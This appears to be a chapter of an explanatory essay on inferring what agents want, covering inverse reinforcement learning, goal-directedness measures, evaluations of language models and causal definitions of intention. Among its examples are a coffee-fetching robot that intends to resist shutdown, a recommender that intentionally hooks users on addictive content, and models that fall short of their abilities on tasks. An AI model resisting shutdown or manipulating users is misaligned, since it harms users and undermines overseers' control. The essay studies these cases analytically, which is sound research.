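Reward shaping is harder to dismiss. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let $\gamma$, slightly less than 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts a reward for each step of delay. If action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaped reward is

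$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains extra reward when it enters a state with a high $\Phi$, loses some while it stays there, and gives back the initial gain when it leaves. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't change that sum, so the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged in every environment.

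What else the behaviour leaves open about the goal depends on how the agent makes mistakes. A perfect agent's choices show only which action is best, but if an agent errs more often when less is at stake, its choices also show how much better that action is. The usual model of such an agent is a softly optimal policy, which takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the action's value and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a policy determines the reward up to shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that keeps the action's average reward the same.

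The mouse on ice shows why this second change matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one mouse gets 1 point for ending up on the right. Another mouse doesn't care where it ends up but enjoys skidding, and gets 3 points for a skid after choosing right and 1 point for a skid after choosing left. Their average rewards are:

| | Choose right | Choose left |
|---|---|---|
| Slips one time in four: likes the right-hand square | 0.75 | 0.25 |
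| Slips one time in four: likes skidding | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Slips three times in four: likes the right-hand square | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Slips three times in four: likes skidding | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The two mice behave identically on the original ice, down to the frequency of their mistakes, but make opposite choices on the slipperier ice. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result about actions that have different effects in a new environment. For any chosen average value, some reward fits the old behaviour and gives those actions that value.

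This ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the current state and action, and not on what happens next. Only shaping then remains, according to an econometrics result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The behaviour can't justify this restriction, which depends on a judgement about the agent. For many engineering purposes none of this matters. Someone who wants to copy a good driver in the same traffic, for example, can use any reward that produces the same driving, but the choice of reward matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the driver was trying to achieve.

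### Watching the agent in other environments

Amin and Singh give an example in which an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Watching the agent after the walls are moved can show which is true. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

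They then ask how fast an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads could learn the rewards. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst, that state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because each round halves the remaining uncertainty for many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

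Nobody has that much control over a real environment, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method's largest error in valuing a square averaged more than 5 points. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible worked well.

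Later results suggest that a few environments can be enough. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two suitably different environments are typically sufficient if the agent is softly optimal and its reward depends only on state and action. A second environment exposes shaping for such a reward because the shaping term has to use the average $\Phi$ of the next state, which changes with the environment. In the setting of *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one expert in one environment is never enough, but a single expert is enough if its environment changes and it adapts. Kenton and colleagues use these same interventions to find agents, so the same experiments can be used both to find agents and to identify their goals.

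### A rational agent and its mirror image

All these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to find a reward and planner with $p(R)=\pi$, and every reward has some planner that satisfies this equation.

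One alternative is always available. Define the anti-planner $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If the cheese is on the right, a mouse that loves cheese and chooses well goes right, and so does a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst option by its own standards. Moving the cheese doesn't distinguish the two, because both mice follow it. Observing them in any number of environments therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

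The second mouse seems absurdly contrived, and one would hope to exclude it by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure the mirror image is about as simple as the original, since a program only has to add two minus signs. Worse, some useless explanations are among the simplest of all:

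- The planner ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whatever pays most at once, and the reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner and reward are the mirror image of the pair just described.

Any program that describes a planner and reward for the agent can also compute the agent's policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three useless pairs. These pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the best explanation, in any programming language that can express both steps briefly.

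A realistic account of a person probably needs far more information. For example, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that such an account is not close to the simplest, but leave this part as a conjecture. They conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these.

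The result is less of a problem for AI systems than for people, because developers know how a system was trained as well as what its policy is. If they reinforced whatever raised a score, they have independent reason to think the system is competent at something close to raising that score, rather than trying to lower it and failing. This tells them more about the planner (how the system turns a goal into behaviour) than about the reward (the goal itself), since a game-playing agent can learn the wrong goal if it coincides with the right one during training.

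### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Behaviour doesn't single out one utility function, so a more modest approach is to measure how well a proposed utility function predicts the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines such a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's intentional stance.

To get a prediction from a utility function $\mathcal U$, the method takes each level of expected utility that some policy achieves and finds the most random policy that achieves it. These policies form a set $\Pi_{\mathcal U}$. The score of the observed policy $\pi$ is

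$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{\mathcal U}}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{pa}^D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well $\pi'$ predicts the agent's choices, and the second how well blind guessing does. The score is the difference, for whichever $\pi'$ predicts best.

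For a single decision, the policies in $\Pi_{\mathcal U}$ are the softly optimal ones:

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid \mathrm{pa}^D)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[\mathcal U\mid d,\mathrm{pa}^D]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[\mathcal U\mid d',\mathrm{pa}^D]\big)}.$$

For a chain of decisions, as in reinforcement learning, the same form holds, but the value also accounts for random choices at later steps. The hypothesis uses soft optimality to allow for agents of every level of competence, because a single mistake would refute a hypothesis that the agent is perfect. Each policy in the set is as random as its expected utility allows, so the hypothesis includes no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and how well it pursues it. Comparing the result with random choice ensures that a goal gets no credit for predictive accuracy that guessing would achieve.

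Consider a mouse that goes right 80% of the time on the original ice, where going right gets the cheese with probability 0.70 and going left with probability 0.30. The best-fitting policy also goes right 80% of the time, which requires $\beta\approx 3.47$. The score is

$$0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2-\log\tfrac12 \approx -0.50+0.69=0.19.$$

If the mouse always goes right, $\beta$ tends to infinity, the prediction becomes certain, and the score is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. It is also $\log 2$ for the goal of being on the right, because always going right is the best policy for that goal too. To separate the two goals, an experimenter can put the cheese on the left in half the trials and let the mouse know each time which side it is on:

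| | Get the cheese | Be on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Original trials, always goes right | log 2 | log 2 |
| New trials, always goes right | 0 | log 2 |
| New trials, always goes towards the cheese | log 2 | 0 |

If the mouse keeps going right, it now moves towards the cheese only half the time. No value of $\beta$ predicts its moves better than $\beta = 0$, so the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts them no better than guessing.

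The score is never negative. It is zero for a policy that chooses at random, and at most $\sum_D\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Larger problems allow higher scores because they give an agent more opportunities to show that its success is no accident. Replacing $\mathcal U$ with $a\,\mathcal U+b$, for any nonzero $a$, leaves the score unchanged. The score is also zero if the agent can't affect $\mathcal U$, as when $\mathcal U$ is constant.

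Since $a$ can be negative, the cheese-lover and its mirror image get the same score, so the measure doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests optionally giving a negative score to policies that do worse than random, which amounts to a normative assumption that agents try to get what they want.

When the utility function is unknown, the observer chooses a set of candidates and takes the highest score that any of them gets. The set can contain every utility function of some target variable. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three candidates matter: the mouse prefers cheese, it prefers no cheese, or it doesn't care. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function and gradient descent can search for the best one, though the search may miss it and give too low a score.

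A high score for a target doesn't show that the agent wants it for its own sake. If the decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, and nothing else connects the decision to the target, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. An agent directed at next week's events, for example, must also be directed at tomorrow's. Side effects can score as high as the intended outcome. If Bob always sets the fire, he scores $\log 2$ for losing the garage, for the insurance payment and for the destruction of Alice's car, since setting the fire is the best way to bring about each of them. The scores could differ only in situations where some of these outcomes occur without the others.

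The paper's experiments used a small grid world with a goal in one corner, a cliff along one edge, and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. In one experiment the agent followed an optimal policy while the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best reward found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
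| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Easier goals generally give lower scores, because more policies reach them and success is weaker evidence of trying. The search kept finding high scores because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicted its path better than the real one. An observer who relied on the search would therefore attribute a narrower goal than the agent had. (In the first row, the search failed to find a function as good as the actual reward.)

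In another experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. When it did so on one step in ten, the score was only 2.4 for the actual reward but 26.1 for the best reward the search found. This is probably because softly optimal agents rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas this agent moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score can be higher for the wrong goal when an agent's mistakes differ from those of a softly optimal agent.

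### How hard language models try

Inverse reinforcement learning on language models has the same ambiguity. Some researchers have tried to reconstruct the rewards that developers used in training, but *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that infinitely many rewards fit the same behaviour. It tries to narrow them down by treating failures specially when fitting the reward. The difficulty with MEG is different, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing exactly the outputs it produces. Computing the score for a model's own text would therefore reveal little, so the observer needs a target outside the text.

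An alternative is to give the model a goal and measure how fully it uses its abilities to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb E[R_\pi]-\mathbb E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb E[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb E[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's result on the task, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies available to an agent with the model's abilities. Suppose random stacking gives a 15 cm tower and the model could build a 17 cm tower if it used its abilities fully. If it builds a 16 cm tower, its score is one half.

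The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, between 5 and 10 cm high:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring their heights with an instrument that gives noisy readings.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** also build those two towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes interrupts.
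- **Combined:** do all of this without being given the heights.

To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

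The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall somewhat short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Two GPT-4 models built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan, which lowered their scores.

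The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't close the gap. Longer conversations weren't the main cause of the gap. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task.

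A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and these aims compete with careful measurement. The study's method is of more lasting interest than its ranking. The eight models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

The two measures can give different results for the same system. A weak model that uses its full ability gets a GD of 1 but may get a low MEG, because its many errors look random. A model that reliably builds the shortest tower gets a high MEG and a negative GD. MEG can also be used to search for an unknown goal, while GD applies only to the goal in the prompt and requires a task that divides into parts.

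Failure can also come from false beliefs about the situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through fully visible grids. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were right for about 70% of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% on average were right in the reconstructed one.

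This suggests that many of the failures came from a poor map and not from the lack of a goal, as with Bob and his cancelled insurance. But the figure needs a baseline, because about half the possible moves in an open grid bring an agent closer to any given square, so some wrong moves would fit a mistaken map by luck. The figure was 88.4% in fairly open grids and only 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. Changing the activity in single layers did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map that the network decodes.

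The same study found a goal that nobody had given the model. When a key was necessary to open a door, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers guess that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Scoring the model on the stated goal alone would count these detours only as errors.

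### Does everything optimise something?

A sceptic can say that every system optimises something. Even the broken thermostat can be described as having the goal of setting 20 degrees. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward for doing whatever the policy does, which supplies such a goal for any system. If a goal is always available, we seem to learn nothing about a system by attributing one to it.

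*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replies that the observer should define utilities over variables that don't include the system's own actions, or else penalise complicated utility functions. A goal then has to predict the behaviour from its effects on something else, which it can do well, badly or not at all. The mouse that always goes right passes this test for the right-hand square, although it might be a clockwork toy. To find out, an experimenter can make the mouse slip three times in four on half the trials, and tell it each time which kind of ice it is on. A mouse that wanted to be on the right would choose left on the slippery ice. The toy still chooses right, which serves the supposed goal in half the trials and defeats it in the other half. Its score for the right-hand square therefore falls to 0, and the only goal that still fits is the empty one of choosing right.

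The experimenter has to score both kinds of trial together. On the slippery ice alone, the toy does as badly as possible at reaching the right-hand square, but the toy would score $\log 2$ again because the measure ignores the sign. More generally, MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the observer has sampled. The paper suggests that comparing scores across interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit, but leaves this to future work.

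The reply has limits. According to the study of GPT-OSS-20B, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures break down when goals are coarse or underspecified, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. The experiment with the growing goal region supports the point about coarse goals, since the best-fitting reward was narrower than the real one. This is an objection to claims that behaviour reveals exactly what a system wants, but the toy mouse's score of 0 for cheese is still a counterexample to the sceptic's claim that any goal fits as well as any other.

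## What it is to intend an outcome

Bob lit a fire that destroyed his garage, brought him an insurance payment and burnt Alice's car. Treating any of these outcomes as his goal predicts his behaviour equally well. To find out which he intended, researchers ask whether he would still have lit the fire if one of the outcomes had been certain to happen anyway. He would not have lit it if the insurer had been going to pay regardless, but he still would have if Alice's car had been going to burn regardless.

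### Three uses of the word

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opened *Intention* (1957) by separating three uses of the word. Bob may intend to burn down his garage next month, before he has done anything about it. He may burn it down intentionally rather than by accident. And he may burn it down with the intention of collecting the insurance. The causal definitions cover only the last use, the intention with which an agent acts.

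An agent can do something intentionally without acting for the sake of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives a case adapted from Anscombe. A man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Bob likewise destroyed Alice's car intentionally, but not with the intention of destroying it. A causal definition that classes the car's destruction as unintended therefore doesn't imply that it was an accident.

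### Would the agent have acted anyway?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a rough test. An agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act not affected whether the outcome occurred. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so one can calculate what it would have done instead, using the agent's own probabilities about how the world works and what state the world is in.

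Their definition builds up in three steps:

- **Intending an act.** The agent had at least one alternative, and no alternative had a higher expected utility.
- **Intending to affect some variables.** Take the values that the variables would have after the act $a$, and suppose that they would have those values anyway. Some alternative $a'$ is then at least as good as $a$. The variables may need others alongside them for this to hold, but the whole set must contain nothing superfluous.
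- **Intending to bring about a particular value.** The agent intends to affect the variable, thinks that the act could produce this value, and expects no other possible value to be better.

The last step deals with cases like a doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing that the operation may be fatal. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the death if the patient dies.

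Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the definition to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the "loop" variant, the side track rejoins the main track before the five, so they survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the loop variant.

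For illustration, let each death cost the agent 1 and the effort of pulling the lever cost 0.1. Pulling it then gives −1.1 in both variants. The agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would make leaving the lever alone at least as good:

| Guaranteed with the lever left alone | Ordinary trolley | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | −5 |
| The five survive | 0 | 0 |
| The trolley hits the man | −6 | −1 |
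| The man dies | −6 | −6 |

In the ordinary case, the agent intends only to save the five people. In the loop case, the agent also intends the trolley to hit the man, because the collision stops it. But the agent doesn't intend his death, because his death without the collision wouldn't stop the trolley.

That verdict depends on separate variables for the collision and the death. If the model has only one variable for both, guaranteeing it gives −1, and the agent does intend the man's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this coarser model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. They accept that intention, like causation, is relative to a model.

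### The definition in full

Ward and colleagues build on this definition, but replace its step from variables to particular outcomes. They illustrate the basic idea with a woman who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

The full definition requires a way to guarantee an outcome in some settings but not others, where a setting fixes every background factor in the model. A contextual intervention on a variable $Y$ does this using a set of settings $\mathbf w^Y$. In those settings, $Y$ takes the value it would have had under the agent's actual policy. In all other settings, its usual function determines its value.

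Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$, and let $REF(\pi)$ be a set of reference policies that it could have followed instead. Interpret the model as the agent's beliefs. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf O$ in setting $\mathbf e$ if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf Y$ that includes $\mathbf O$, and each variable $Y$ in it has a set of settings $\mathbf w^Y$. For the variables in $\mathbf O$, these sets all include $\mathbf e$.
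2. Some reference policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{\mathbf Y_{\pi\mid \mathbf W}}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf W$ is the collection of the sets $\mathbf w^Y$.

3. The inequality fails for any proper subset of $\mathbf Y$ or of any $\mathbf w^Y$.

The left-hand side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $\mathbf Y$ occurred, in the chosen settings, just as they do under $\pi$. If the alternative is then at least as good, those outcomes were the agent's reason for preferring $\pi$. The last condition, minimality, excludes anything that did not contribute to this reason.

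### Sorting Bob's outcomes

Setting the fire gives Bob 40, and the only reference policy is to do nothing. The example involves no chance, so there is just one setting. Each row below shows what doing nothing would be worth if the outcome were guaranteed:

| Guaranteed without a fire | Utility of doing nothing | Compared with 40 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | lower | |
| Insurer pays | 100 − 0 = 100 | higher | intended |
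| Garage lost | 100 − 60 = 40 | equal | intended as a means |
| Car destroyed | 0 | lower | side effect |

If the garage is lost without a fire, the insurer still pays for it, and Bob ends up as well off as he would have been after the fire. The inequality holds when the two outcomes are equal, so he intends to lose the garage, although he would rather have kept it. Grouping the car with the payment doesn't make the car intended. Guaranteeing both would give Bob 100, but so would guaranteeing the payment alone, so the pair isn't minimal.

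Ward and colleagues illustrate the treatment of means with a coffee-fetching robot. To succeed, it has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. If any of these steps were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out of its plan. It therefore intends all of them, including resisting shutdown.

However, the verdict on the garage is fragile because it rests on a tie. Suppose the act of striking the match also gives Bob 1 point of enjoyment. The fire is now worth 41, while a guaranteed loss of the garage still leaves him with 40. No minimal set contains the garage any more, so its loss counts as unintended, even though he gets the payment in the same way as before. The problem disappears if the modeller adds a variable for the enjoyment, because guaranteeing both the enjoyment and the loss of the garage gives 41, and neither is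 enough alone.

The calculation also depends on using Bob's own model. In the version with the unread letter, the fire gives him −60 under the objective model, so doing nothing is better even when no outcome is guaranteed. The empty set then satisfies the inequality, so no larger set can be minimal. An observer who used the objective model would conclude that Bob set the fire without intending any outcome.

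### Agents with several reasons

The simple test fails when an agent has more reasons than it needs. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. None of these alone would have persuaded her. Suppose the donation costs her 6 and each benefit is worth 4, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If any one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth only 4. She would still give, so by the simple test she intended none of the benefits.

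If two benefits were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 8, and she would no longer give. Each pair is a minimal set, and each benefit belongs to a pair, so Alice intends all three benefits individually. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but adding the newsletter to a pair doesn't make the pair more effective, so the newsletter is a side effect. Oddly, with these numbers the definition implies that Alice intends each benefit and each pair of benefits, but not all three together, because that set isn't minimal.

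An older definition, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues formulated for influence diagrams in 2015, has trouble with such cases. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) describes it as a test that forbids an outcome, instead of guaranteeing it, and checks whether the agent's best policy changes. Ashton considers a man with two insurance policies who bombs his own plane to collect the payouts. If either payout is forbidden, he would still plant the bomb for the other, so under this definition he appears to intend neither. Guaranteeing outcomes in sets gives the right answer. Suppose each insurance policy pays 100 and the alternative to bombing is a shopping trip worth 1. Bombing yields 200, while shopping yields 101 with one payout guaranteed and 201 with both. He would go shopping only if both payouts were guaranteed, so he intends both.

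Minimality can also exclude an outcome that the agent wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying has a utility of -1, and the grades and the job have a utility of 10 each, for a total of 19. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, which is less than 19. If the grades were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 20, because the job follows from the grades. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore sufficient, so no minimal set includes the job, and the student doesn't count as intending to get it.

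This is plainly wrong, and the 2024 definition gives the same result because it uses the same minimality condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring. The accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set, and she intends both. As with Bob's thrill, the definition gives a sensible result if each thing the agent values for its own sake has its own variable.

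### Outcomes the agent intends only in some settings

Both definitions easily handle the earlier example of Louis, who runs over his uncle without recognising him. Ward and colleagues rely on his mistaken model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first check whether he intended the act. He didn't, because he would have preferred not to hit a pedestrian, so they don't need to consider which outcomes he intended by it.

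The contextual intervention is necessary because an action's outcome can depend on chance. Ward and colleagues borrow Ashton's example of a robot surgeon operating on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. If, for illustration, surgery succeeds one time in ten and survival is worth 1, operating is worth 0.1. If the patient is then guaranteed to survive in only the settings where surgery would have succeeded, withholding surgery is also worth 0.1, which satisfies the inequality. Settings in which the patient dies contribute nothing, so minimality excludes them. The robot therefore intentionally causes the patient's survival if surgery succeeds, but if the patient dies, it causes the death without intending to.

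An agent can intend an outcome even when it is unlikely to succeed. A sniper who takes a one-in-a-thousand shot and kills the target intentionally caused the death. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) includes this among its proposed conditions for a definition that courts could apply to software. If long odds ruled out intent, people could freely attempt crimes that were unlikely to succeed.

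The 2018 definition also gives the right answer for the surgeon, but it gives the wrong one when the best outcome is beyond the agent's control. Ward and colleagues show this with a system that recommends videos to maximise watch time. It can show people what they like, or addictive content that they'll watch whatever their tastes. The system gets a very high reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't cause users to fall asleep.

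Suppose that the user is awake on four nights in five, that addictive content earns 1 point on those nights, and that a night asleep earns 8 points whatever is on. The addictive policy is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. Content that the user would refuse to watch is worth 1.6, all from the nights asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends only the best possible outcome, which is the night asleep, and not the viewing that its choice of content brings about. Under the 2024 definition, it intends the viewing and not the night asleep. This is because fixing watch time on the waking nights raises the alternative's value to 2.4, while fixing it on the nights asleep changes nothing.

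Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed that the best-outcome condition sounds strange when luck plays a large part. They thought it more natural to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot than "intends" to. They suggested that an account of hope might include all reasonably good outcomes. Such an account would cover the viewing on waking nights, but would still include the nights asleep, which the system can't influence.

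### Intention, causation and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome unless its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Actual causation refines the idea that an outcome wouldn't have happened without its cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain why this is needed with an example in which Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, yet she broke it. The refined test lets us hold other facts at their actual values, such as Billy not throwing. If Suzy hadn't thrown either, the bottle would have survived, so her throw was a cause.

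If the outcome would be the same in some setting under the reference policy, guaranteeing it in that setting changes nothing. The setting can then be removed from the set without affecting the inequality, which contradicts the set's minimality. It follows that an agent never intentionally causes what it believes it can't influence, which is why the recommender doesn't intend its users to fall asleep.

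This argument proves more than the theorem requires. In the agent's model, the intended outcome must be one that wouldn't happen under the alternative, with no other facts held fixed. So if Suzy knows that Billy will throw if she doesn't, she doesn't intentionally shatter the bottle. The same goes for a hired killer who is certain that a second killer will do the job if he refuses. This verdict seems too lenient, but a modeller can avoid it by adding a variable for how the victim dies. If the killer's fee depends on using his own poison, guaranteeing a death by that poison would remove his reason to act.

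Another pair of theorems connects intention with the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of $X$ only if there is a directed path from its decision through $X$ to a utility. For any diagram with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes an outcome of $X$ intended. The same path criterion applies to instrumental control incentives, so a designer who removes every such path rules out both the incentive and the intention, subject to the earlier warning about misleading diagrams.

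A path only shows that an intention is possible, and on particular models the two notions often differ:

- **Unwelcome effects.** Bob has an incentive on the cough that the smoke gives him. But guaranteeing a cough would make doing nothing worth −5, which gives him no reason to leave the garage standing, so he doesn't intend it.
- **Variables and values.** The robot surgeon has an incentive on whether the patient lives. The definition of intention also identifies which of the two outcomes it is trying to bring about.
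- **Redundant ends.** There is an incentive on the student's job, since losing it would reduce her utility from 19 to 9. In the simple model, she nevertheless fails to intend it.

An intention also differs from an incentive in that it depends on the policy the agent actually follows, whereas an incentive must exist under every optimal policy. Suppose we add a variable for whether the user gets hooked to the recommender example without the sleeping users, and that showing people what they like and showing them addictive content are both optimal. The system has no instrumental control incentive to hook the user, because doing so would add nothing under the helpful policy. But a system that follows the addictive policy can still intend to hook its users, if the alternative is showing them content they wouldn't watch. So a system can manipulate people intentionally even when an analysis finds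 that it has no incentive to.

### The bomber who needs only seeming deaths

The distinction between a means and a side effect is central to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end where it would forbid the same harm as a means. In the standard example, a tactical bomber destroys a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, while a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will.

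*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) sets out a challenge to this distinction that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised in 1981. The terror bomber could say that he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. So perhaps he intends only their apparent deaths, and the real ones are a side effect. Philippa Foot had given a similar example, in which explorers trapped in a flooding cave use dynamite to blast out a fat man stuck in its mouth. She thought it ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. But she admitted that it is hard to say how closely a harm must be connected to what someone aims at before it counts as part of the aim, a difficulty known as the problem of closeness.

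Under the causal definitions, whether the bomber intends the civilians' deaths depends on the diagram. In one diagram, the bombs kill the civilians, their deaths make them appear dead, and that appearance leads the enemy to surrender. If the deaths were guaranteed, the enemy would surrender even without the bombs, so the bomber intends the deaths. In another diagram, the bombs separately cause the deaths and the appearance of death, and only the appearance leads to surrender. Guaranteeing the deaths would not bring about the surrender without the bombs, so the deaths are a side effect.

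One can choose between the diagrams by asking whether the civilians would have seemed dead if the bombs had fallen and everyone had survived. With ordinary bombs, the survivors would have got up and walked away, so the appearance depends on the deaths. Two replies to Bennett rest on the same point. *Plans and their Accomplishment* holds that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by making them dead. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* adds that he could have used holograms or mind-altering drugs to fake the scene, but adopted killing as his means.

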